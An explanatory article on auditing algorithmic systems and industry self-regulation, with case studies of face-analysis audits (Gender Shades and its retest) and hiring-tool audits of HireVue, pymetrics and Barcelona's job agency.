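# Third-party AI audits and industry self-regulation: what effective auditing needs and where it has failed

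## What an AI audit is and who carries it out

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against a stated standard. The standard may be a law, a technical threshold or a public promise by the company. Auditors have examined software that ranks job applicants, decides on loans, picks the audience for housing advertisements and analyses faces. More recently they have turned to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The company or agency under examination is the auditee. In a third-party audit, an organisation outside the auditee does the checking. Under self-regulation, companies write and enforce their own rules, alone or through an industry body. Third-party audits and self-regulation often coexist, and governments are still deciding how much of each to require.

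In *Assessing AI*, a survey of the field for the Center for Democracy & Technology (a US digital rights group), Bogen (2025) found that people use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Bogen warned that this confusion leads them to expect different things from the same exercise.

### Audits, evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as comparing a product's real behaviour with expectations that someone has already spelled out. An evaluation doesn't require that comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. For example, an employer carries out an evaluation when it runs a hiring tool on a thousand old applications and counts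 how many women the tool recommends. The evaluation becomes part of an audit when an auditor compares the count with a threshold, checks the records behind it and states a conclusion that other people can rely on. The confidence that the conclusion deserves is called its assurance, and it falls as the auditor takes more of the company's statements on trust.

An impact assessment is wider and vaguer than an audit, and considers whom a tool might affect and how. Raji and colleagues note that the company usually writes the assessment itself, and that it may cover trade-offs and design choices that no test would measure. A certification is narrower than either, a formal statement that a product, company or auditor has met a standard. An audit often supplies the evidence for it. Food producers in the United States, for example, earn an organic label through audits against a federal standard.

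AI auditors mostly lack a standard of that kind. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing, interviewed leading practitioners and collected 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools; most built their own. The head of internal audit at a social media company told the researchers, "There are literally no standards." In 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* still described the field as fragmented and the work as largely ad hoc.

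### Who does the auditing

Much auditing happens inside companies. Staff auditors know the system and can reach the people who built it. None of the 11 staff auditors in the survey reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, whereas 58% of the 12 hired auditors and 50% of the 16 independent ones did, though these groups are very small. Companies sometimes act on what their own auditors find. The press reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. But outsiders seldom learn of such reviews or of what the company did in response.

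A company can instead commission an audit from an outside firm, which it chooses and pays. The client often has a say in what the public sees. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for links to their work, only four supplied audit results, and several of the others cited client confidentiality. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, told them that clients would not hire a firm that insisted on disclosure.

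A court may appoint a monitor, or the parties to a dispute may agree on one, and the order or agreement then sets at least part of the monitor's job. For example, in a settlement over housing discrimination, the US Department of Justice required Meta to engage an outside reviewer to check its advertising system against measures set out in the settlement.

Regulators can audit too, as when the Food and Drug Administration reviews a medical AI tool before it reaches the market. They have legal powers that no private auditor has, but they often lack staff and data. Raji and colleagues report that the agency has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks, which rest on limited, retrospective data.

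Finally, some auditors work uninvited. Journalists at ProPublica analysed the scores that the company Northpointe sold to courts to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and showed that they wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. These auditors need nobody's consent to publish, but they are limited to information they can gather from outside. One journalist in the survey named the law as the biggest barrier, because collecting data automatically can break a website's terms of service and, on some readings, a federal computer crime statute.

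Authors disagree about which of these people are "third parties". Costanza-Chock and colleagues call a hired firm a second party and reserve "third party" for auditors who have no contract with the auditee, such as ProPublica. Raji and colleagues report a different convention, in which a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit. Under that convention, a non-profit that Facebook engaged to study its effect on human rights in Myanmar qualifies, but the work of journalists and academics does not count as auditing at all. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of commercial influence, but they expect that auditees will often pay them, and they call for urgent work on other ways of paying.

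It is therefore hard to tell from the label how free an auditor is. Bogen proposes treating independence as a matter of degree and checking whether the company controls which systems the auditor examines and which questions the auditor may ask, who decides on publication, and whether the auditor hopes for more work from the same client or its competitors.

### The four-fifths rule and disparate impact

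Many audits of hiring and lending tools rely on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool passes. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

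Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The tool in the example passes because its ratio is exactly 0.8. If it had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

A flag is a reason to investigate further, but it does not settle whether the employer broke the law, partly because the ratio does not account for sample size. Even if the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap as wide as 50 against 40 in roughly one batch of applicants in six. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,000 of 10,000 women advance, the ratio is still 0.8, but chance is no longer a believable explanation. Bogen describes the 80% figure as the usual first test and says that tests of statistical significance generally follow if the matter goes to court.

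An impact ratio also doesn't determine whether a tool is lawful. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a rule or tool that is neutral on its face may still be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, such as one defined by race or sex. The employer can defend the tool by showing that it is related to the job and necessary to the business. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another method that would serve the employer as well with a smaller gap between groups. The ratio measures neither the tool's relevance to the job and the business nor whether such an alternative exists.

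The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, also could not have made the rule binding. The EEOC was one of the federal agencies that adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In a statement on its 2026 regulatory agenda, the EEOC says its power to issue binding regulations under Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute, is limited to procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

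The EEOC may soon rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent a proposal to do so to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected final action on the main part in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and said that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported in August 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had joined other federal agencies in giving up disparate impact cases. The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect push companies to make decisions based on race. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, and New York City's law on hiring tools still requires auditors to calculate impact ratios.

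### What the auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and study its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). Outside-the-box access covers sources beyond the model itself, such as training data, documentation, internal test results and conversations with staff.

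These definitions broadly follow Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, though they too vary by author. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class them as outside-the-box access. A company that says it gave an auditor "white-box access" therefore needs to list what the auditor received. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit's result without knowing what access the auditor had and what methods they used.

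### Self-regulation or outside scrutiny

One argument for letting companies check themselves is that employees understand a product's quirks and can test it long before outsiders know it exists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, who first examine what a model can do and then whether the safeguards suffice. It says outside assessors complement that work "where appropriate". Some supporters also doubt that governments could keep up. The investor Kai-Fu Lee said in 2021 that no government could evaluate every company in person, and that audits could create a self-monitoring mechanism that might work better than regulation. His proposal also relied on third-party watchdogs and on shareholders who cared about the results.

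The other main argument against outside audits is confidentiality. Training methods are trade secrets, and a detailed account of a model's safeguards could help someone defeat them. Brundage and colleagues accept this but still favour outside audits, because companies already share secrets under contract with financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. On that reasoning, confidentiality justifies keeping some details from the public but is a weak reason to refuse an outside audit.

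Advocates of outside audits base their case on conflict of interest. A developer profits from an early launch and also judges whether the launch is safe. Brundage and colleagues say such a developer "checks its own homework", and they describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off before they are ready. Raji and colleagues cite Google, which dismissed researchers from its internal AI team and blocked their criticism of large language models, and Facebook, which reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. These are individual cases, and Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a counterexample. Several people whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed said that company lawyers may prefer that nobody check for problems, since a firm that has never measured discrimination in its model can say it did not know about it.

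Both camps have a stake in the outcome. The Forum represents the companies that would face the audits, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Hiring an outside auditor does not remove the conflict of interest, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to soften its findings.

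This is why people worry about audit washing, in which a company uses a weak or narrow audit to reassure customers and regulators about problems the auditor never examined. Costanza-Chock and colleagues warn that unclear claims of having passed an audit may make harm worse. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the auditing firm Parity, wanted the law to define "audit" because she feared that a legal requirement for audits would bring a rush of disingenuous firms offering them. O'Neil feared that a legal definition would be so narrow that it would miss what matters. The survey's respondents split almost evenly on the point.

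Even a sound test can leave other objections to a system unanswered. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that accuracy did not address the legal actions over how the company had obtained its photographs of faces.

A thorough audit can also fail to bring about changes. In the survey, 28 of 43 auditors said they lacked a commitment from auditees to fix the problems they found within a set time, and 80% had at some point recommended changes that the auditee did not make. These responses show that many auditors had no means of insisting on their recommendations. However, they come from a small, mostly American group describing its own work, and they do not show how often companies ignore advice.

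A reader can put the same four questions to any audit, in any industry:

- **Who chose and paid the auditor?** The answer shows who could have steered the findings or withheld the next contract.
- **What could the auditor see?** An auditor who saw only outputs cannot vouch for the training data.
- **What did the auditor measure, and against what standard?** A good impact ratio is no evidence that a hiring tool picks capable people.
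- **What followed?** The auditee may have changed the system, withdrawn it, published the report or done nothing.

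## Face analysis software: audits made without the companies' consent

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Companies sold this feature, called gender classification, as part of face analysis services that also estimated traits such as age. Face recognition, which matches a face to a particular person, is a separate task.

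Joy Buolamwini began the work as a graduate student at MIT, after finding that face-tracking software detected her dark-skinned face consistently only when she wore a white mask. None of the three companies commissioned the audit, though Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research and Microsoft's product was one of those audited.

### Photographs, labels and products

The public collections of faces that researchers used to measure accuracy contained few dark-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the faces in two of these collections by skin type and found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for gender classification. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, so a product could misclassify all of them and still score above 95%.

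They therefore built their own test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and people in the African and Nordic countries tend to have skin colours near opposite ends of the human range. The portraits were also easy for the software to analyse, since most of the politicians faced the camera with a neutral expression or a smile.

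Gender Shades classified skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, six categories that dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Three annotators, including the paper's two authors, labelled each face, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The study then grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. It used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many shades of skin. It inferred sex from names, titles and appearance. The products offered only "male" and "female", so the audit could not show how they treated people who are neither.

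In April and May 2017 the auditors submitted the portraits to Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. They had black-box access through interfaces open to any software developer. The table shows the share of each group that the products labelled with the wrong sex.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
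| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's results show why the auditors divided people by skin type and sex together. The overall error rate was 6.3%, and the rate for women was 10.7%, but that average combined 1.7% for lighter women with 20.8% for darker women. Across the three products, darker women made up 21% of the portraits and between 61% and 72% of the errors. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a committee of the US Congress that the error rate reached 47% for women in some of the darker skin types, close to the 50% expected from guessing. She traced the method to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who showed in 1989 that courts rejected Black women's discrimination claims unless the women could prove bias against all women or all Black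 people.

The Nordic portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. The auditors therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the politicians varied most in skin type. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no other errors. This check is useful but limited, because the South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

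The audit is weaker on causes, which are much harder to establish than a gap in accuracy when an auditor has only black-box access. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that dark skin might correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, altered the skin tone in photographs and found that skin type did not drive the errors. They also ruled out hair length by cropping out the hair, and found that lip and eye make-up strongly predicted a "female" label. Most of these researchers worked at IBM, which had an interest in the answer, but they did not dispute that the products misclassified darker-skinned women most often.

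### The retest in 2018

On 19 December 2017, the auditors sent IBM, Microsoft and Megvii the paper with the company names removed. The results reached the press in February 2018, with the companies named. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after the auditors sent the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the products again on 21 August 2018. They added Amazon, because it was promoting its Rekognition service to police, and Kairos, a small firm that had responded publicly to the first audit.

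| Product | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter men, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% | 8.7% |

Errors fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out, and no company gave up accuracy on other groups to achieve this. IBM still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

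Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit didn't name, can't serve as a control group because Raji and Buolamwini measured them only once. Amazon's 31.4% error rate may have been better or worse than its rate in 2017. The companies named in the first audit were chosen for their size and public software demonstrations, not at random, and such firms may have been quicker to fix faults anyway. Kairos had also read the first audit and taken it seriously, so the publicity had affected it too.

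IBM's account further weakens the causal claim. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*, IBM's Ruchir Puri said that the new model had been eight to nine months in the making and "isn't specifically a response to her paper". Work on it would therefore have begun around the middle of 2017, months before IBM received the warning.

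Another difficulty is that the companies knew what the test was. The auditors had not given them the portraits before the retest, but the published paper explained how to assemble the set, and Buolamwini told Congress that IBM and Microsoft researchers had reproduced comparable data. A company could therefore have tuned its product to portraits of politicians without improving it much elsewhere. The results also depend heavily on the scoring. On its own replica of the set, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women, while the auditors measured 17%, because IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. In the original audit, IBM's software had been least confident about darker women, so such a rule is likely to drop many of the hardest cases.

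Even so, there is good evidence that the audit had some effect. All three named companies improved within about six months of the warning, mainly on the group at issue, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced their updates. Megvii had not said publicly whether it would improve its product (Fortune, 2018), but its silence is weak evidence either way, since it cut the error for darker women by more than either of the others. Naming the companies probably sped up the repairs, but a single retest cannot show by how much.

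### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the results the day after they appeared in the press. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, called the paper misleading. He mainly objected that it tested face analysis but drew conclusions about face recognition, which relies on different technology and data. *Note to Press* (2019), from the US technology think tank ITIF, accused journalists of the same confusion.

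Wood also said that the auditors had not disclosed a confidence threshold and had used a version of Rekognition that Amazon had since improved in November 2018. Amazon recommended that police accept only matches with at least 99% confidence. The company tested the new version on more than 12,000 photographs of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification.

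Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarised Buolamwini's reply. She argued that customers often keep older versions and default settings, that software can give wrong results with high confidence, and that police can use gender classification to narrow a search. She also pointed out that Amazon had said too little about its test photographs for anyone to judge the result. A sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition undercut Amazon's position on thresholds by telling reporters, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

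Amazon was right that an error rate for guessing sex does not measure how often the software misidentifies suspects. But its own test could not replace an outside one, because the company published neither the photographs nor the error rates for each group. The test also sorted people by ethnicity, so an average could have hidden the results for the darkest-skinned women. Wood and a colleague had also claimed that the auditors' method was unavailable. Buolamwini called this verifiably false because her thesis had described the method in 2017. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition* reported that about 45 researchers had signed a letter urging Amazon to stop selling the service to police. By June 2019, the letter had more than 70 signatures.

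### Withdrawals and later tests

The largest changes came in June 2020, during protests in the United States against racism and police violence. IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police until Congress regulated it. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) described IBM's exit as a reaction to the protests but traced it partly to *Gender Shades*. The audit had supplied evidence that campaigners and politicians could cite, but the companies took two years to go beyond technical fixes. Their promises were voluntary, and they could withdraw them.

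In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that guessed a person's gender, age and emotions. Outsiders could then no longer repeat the original test on IBM's or Microsoft's public services, so there are only a few years of evidence on whether the gains lasted.

The evidence from *Saving Face* (2020) is mixed. It tested Microsoft, Amazon and a third company, Clarifai, on photographs of celebrities. Clarifai, whose gender classifier no one had publicly audited before, had notably larger gaps between groups than the other two. This suggests that Microsoft's and Amazon's repairs carried over to new photographs, although one unaudited company is a small basis for comparison. Amazon and Clarifai also estimated age only slightly better than chance, so attention to gender classification had not made Amazon's whole service reliable.

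*Two-Face* (2021) was less encouraging. It tested products from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ on ordinary and deliberately distorted photographs, and found accuracy gaps of at least 25% between ethnic groups even on the undistorted ones. Microsoft's product performed best overall, but its lowest scores were all for Black women. Its near-perfect result on the parliamentary portraits evidently did not carry over to every set of faces.

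Face recognition, the use that worried critics most, required separate tests. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 algorithms, a majority of the industry. In deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the algorithm. African American women regularly had the highest rates of false matches. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) found that Amazon's and Face++'s recognition products were each more than 97.3% accurate, while Microsoft's was 82.9% accurate and did better on men. Microsoft had made the fewest errors in both rounds of the gender audit, so a company's rank on one task is a poor guide to its rank on the other.

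IBM responded to the criticism by assembling a collection of a million more varied faces. It took the photographs from Flickr without asking the people in them, who had no part in the dispute.

### The law on uninvited testing

Buolamwini and Gebru faced fairly low legal risk because they used the products much as a paying developer would. Auditors who collect data automatically or set up fake accounts, as some tests of job advertising require, face more risk because a company can close their accounts or sue if they break its terms of service. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform.

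The more serious threat in the United States has been the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that carries criminal penalties for accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination using fictitious profiles, a federal district court held that merely breaking a site's terms would not violate the act. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but left open whether contract terms alone can make access unauthorised. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and it is unclear whether a test for racial bias counts as security research.

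Recent proposals try to fill that gap with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) called on developers of general-purpose AI to offer this protection and to accept reports of a broad range of flaws, as software companies already do for security holes. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its own AI systems as authorised and to waive conflicting terms of service. Both schemes depend on the company's agreement, so they offer least to auditors of the companies that most want to avoid a test, and protecting those auditors would require a change in the law.

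## HireVue, pymetrics and Barcelona's job service: audits the owner agreed to

Buolamwini and Gebru could test face analysis software without permission because any developer could send it photographs. Hiring software is harder to examine from outside. Employers hold the applications, vendors hold the models, and applicants often see only a rejection. An auditor who wants to see more usually needs the owner's agreement. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) calls an audit done with that agreement a cooperative audit. The owner may provide source code, staff time or years of records, but can also influence what the auditor asks.

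### HireVue's video interviews

HireVue sells employers software for interviewing applicants without an interviewer. Applicants answer set questions on a webcam, and the software can score the recordings. Some versions also scored facial movements. EPIC's *In re HireVue* recounts the privacy group's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue used facial recognition while denying it. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) reported that AI researchers had called the company's methods "digital snake oil" in 2019, and that HireVue sought independent evaluations partly to win trust.

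One of the evaluators, Cathy O'Neil's firm ORCAA, did its work in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of the product, ready-made assessments for early-career jobs, including campus recruitment. Applicants recorded answers and played psychometric games, and the software scored them on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability. The highest-ranked applicants advanced to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

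ORCAA described the audit as "an extended conversation". It read HireVue's documentation and interviewed HireVue staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It asked them how the algorithm could fail and what that would mean for them. It then worked with HireVue to rank their concerns and drew up a list of remedies. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said the company had not restricted access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on the people affected. O'Neil said she could not comment.

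ORCAA's report describes how HireVue tested its own models but gives no impact ratio for any of them, so readers can't tell how close any assessment came to failing. HireVue would withhold an assessment if the gap between groups was statistically significant and also large, judged mainly by the four-fifths rule. If the evidence was partial, HireVue would advise the client not to reject people based on the scores.

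The interviews and the analysis they prompted found problems. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little speech. The rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in human scoring rates. The report does not say whether the affected candidates then did better or worse.

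ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue quoted that line in its January 2021 press release and described the audited product as "a representative use case". But ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, and had encouraged the company to pick a challenging one. The audit also left out custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as sales or length of service for a particular client.

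Critics also objected that HireVue announced the audit and the end of its facial analysis together. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* pointed out that HireVue had decided to phase out facial analysis before ORCAA began its audit, and that readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page report. Liz O'Sullivan, then at the monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field" by turning a thoughtful analysis into marketing.

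HireVue replied that it had published the report and that the press release had specified the scenario. Zuloaga said the chosen case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. The press release did mention early-career hiring, so HireVue did not completely hide the audit's scope. But it called the case "representative" even though its auditor had said it might not be, and few readers would have opened the report to find that out.

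ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word on which remedies it had carried out. ORCAA checked that the software predicted the scores trained human reviewers would have given, but this does not show that high scorers do the job better. HireVue hired another firm, Landers Workforce Science, to audit its psychological testing.

### pymetrics and the promise in its code

pymetrics, a start-up founded in 2013, screened applicants with twelve computer games based on psychological experiments. For each job, the employer's best current staff, typically 50 to 100 people, played the games first. pymetrics then trained a model to find applicants who played as they did. Before releasing a model, it ran the model on the games of more than 10,000 earlier players who had volunteered their sex and race, and compared the groups' pass rates. It promised that every model would satisfy the four-fifths rule whether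 the employer took the top 50% of players or the top 30%.

Christo Wilson's team at Northeastern University checked that promise in the summer of 2020. The auditors considered working unpaid, but thought this would exploit the graduate students involved and set a precedent that only well-funded auditors could follow. Instead, pymetrics paid the university a grant in full before the auditors delivered their findings. The company therefore could not withhold the money if it disliked the result, although auditors paid this way might still hope for further work.

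The contract let the team publish its findings even if they were unfavourable. Confidentiality covered only source code, data and internal manuals. pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly, and it could comment on drafts but not control them. To see the code, Wilson had to sign an agreement not to take a job with a pymetrics competitor. Wilson published that agreement in *Algorithm Audits*, along with the contract, the budget and the work plan.

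pymetrics provided eight notebooks, files that combine program code with notes and results. One was the blank template that its data scientists filled in for each client, and seven came from completed projects. Only one of the seven came with the data used to train and test the model, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They also watched a data scientist build and release a model, to check that the notebooks matched current practice. They asked five questions.

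| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use sex or race as an input? | No, pymetrics used them only to test finished models |
| Can a client get a biased model past the test by supplying corrupted data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Can a careless or dishonest employee release a biased model? | The software would allow it, but a second data scientist had to review the work against a checklist of more than 100 questions |
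| Does the way pymetrics fills in missing data distort the test? | Not enough to change the result |

The last question, which took the most statistical work, concerned missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median score of all players. The auditors found that some groups had more gaps than others, and that men and women differed significantly on 19 or 30 of the 64 measures, depending on the statistical test, so a single median could misrepresent some groups. The auditors filled the gaps by several other methods and retested the model. It still met the four-fifths rule as long as the employer accepted at least the top 20% of players, a stricter cut-off than either of those in pymetrics's promise.

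The audit's weakness is that pymetrics helped decide what it would cover. Before work began, the two sides agreed that the auditors would not question the four-fifths rule, the choice of groups or the decision to test models only after training. They also agreed not to test combined groups such as Black women, the kind for which *Gender Shades* had found the highest error rates. The paper's reasons are that the EEOC did not treat such groups as protected, and that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could lead to a legal dispute. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics.

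In the auditors' defence, pymetrics did not know which tests they would run, and the paper states that pymetrics employees did not alter the methods or results. The Northeastern team also wrote a separate report by itself, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), which it later published with one section removed at pymetrics's request because it contained trade secrets. So pymetrics had a say in the standard but not in the tests. The audit is good evidence that the company's standard process did what the company promised, but weak evidence that the promise was enough to protect applicants.

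The auditors also did not examine whether the games predict performance at work, which they said was beyond their expertise as computer scientists. They urged pymetrics to publish its confidential studies of this question. They also could not confirm that the roughly 10,000 earlier players resembled the people who would apply for a given job. pymetrics said it retested models on real applicants after release, but the audit did not cover those checks.

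### Barcelona's job service from vacancy to shortlist

In Barcelona the auditor had records of real candidates but could not see the software's workings. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with employers. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed the process through seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
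3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns a set of profiles.
6. The analyst reads them and chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

Galdón-Clavell works at the auditing firm Eticas. The audit was part of an EU research project, and the funding conditions limited it to bias and fairness.

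The agency supplied about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The records included sex, age, country of origin, education, sector, salary band and how far the candidate got. Sex was missing from 24% of them and country of origin from 14.5%. They did not include candidates' skills, qualifications or work experience. The agency had not recorded which keywords analysts used, which profiles the platform left out or why analysts rejected people. TalentClue let analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody had logged whether they did. The vendor had not shown the agency or the auditor how the platform ranked profiles.

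Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those recorded as hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gaps appeared when Galdón-Clavell divided the shortlisting results by type of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
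| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men in competing for low-paid and part-time jobs, but worse for other jobs. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the ratio was 0.77. The vacancies matched to women also had minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average, and a gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over, who were 15.6% of the city's labour force, did not appear in the data. The agency may have failed to reach them, analysts or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have cut them from the dataset.

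Two other gaps were wider but rested on less data. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist in 3.51% of cases, against 11.89% for men, but there were only 285 such records. Spanish candidates reached it in 10.27% of cases, against 5.80% for those from other EU countries, but the audit could not account for language skills or foreign qualifications.

Galdón-Clavell argues that this system would have passed an audit of overall hiring rates. That is probably right, although the hiring figures are doubtful because the agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions. With the right data, an auditor who examined only the tool could have found some of the gaps by breaking down the results by salary. But no test of TalentClue would have revealed that analysts worked without written criteria, or that older people were missing before the search began. In the two vendor audits, the auditors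 examined a product and did not follow applicants through an employer's whole process.

The Barcelona data cannot show what caused the gaps. Candidates with more education were 40–42% less likely to reach a shortlist than high school graduates, and women were more likely to have degrees, so a preference against overqualified applicants could explain part of the gap between women and men. The significance tests also treat each record as independent, although one person can appear in many records, so the results are probably less certain than the tests suggest.

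An auditor would also have reached different conclusions in 2017 and 2022. Between those years, the gap in shortlisting between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points to less than 1.3, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring, a record of search terms and contracts that require vendors to share their test results. The paper does not report whether the agency adopted any of these measures.

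### Disability and age claims against hiring software

The vendor audits concentrated on sex and race, though HireVue also tested its models for age. ORCAA reported that HireVue considered disability "when possible", because employers often don't collect the data. HireVue (2023) later announced another round of audits, designed around New York City's planned rules. These audits covered race, gender and the two combined.

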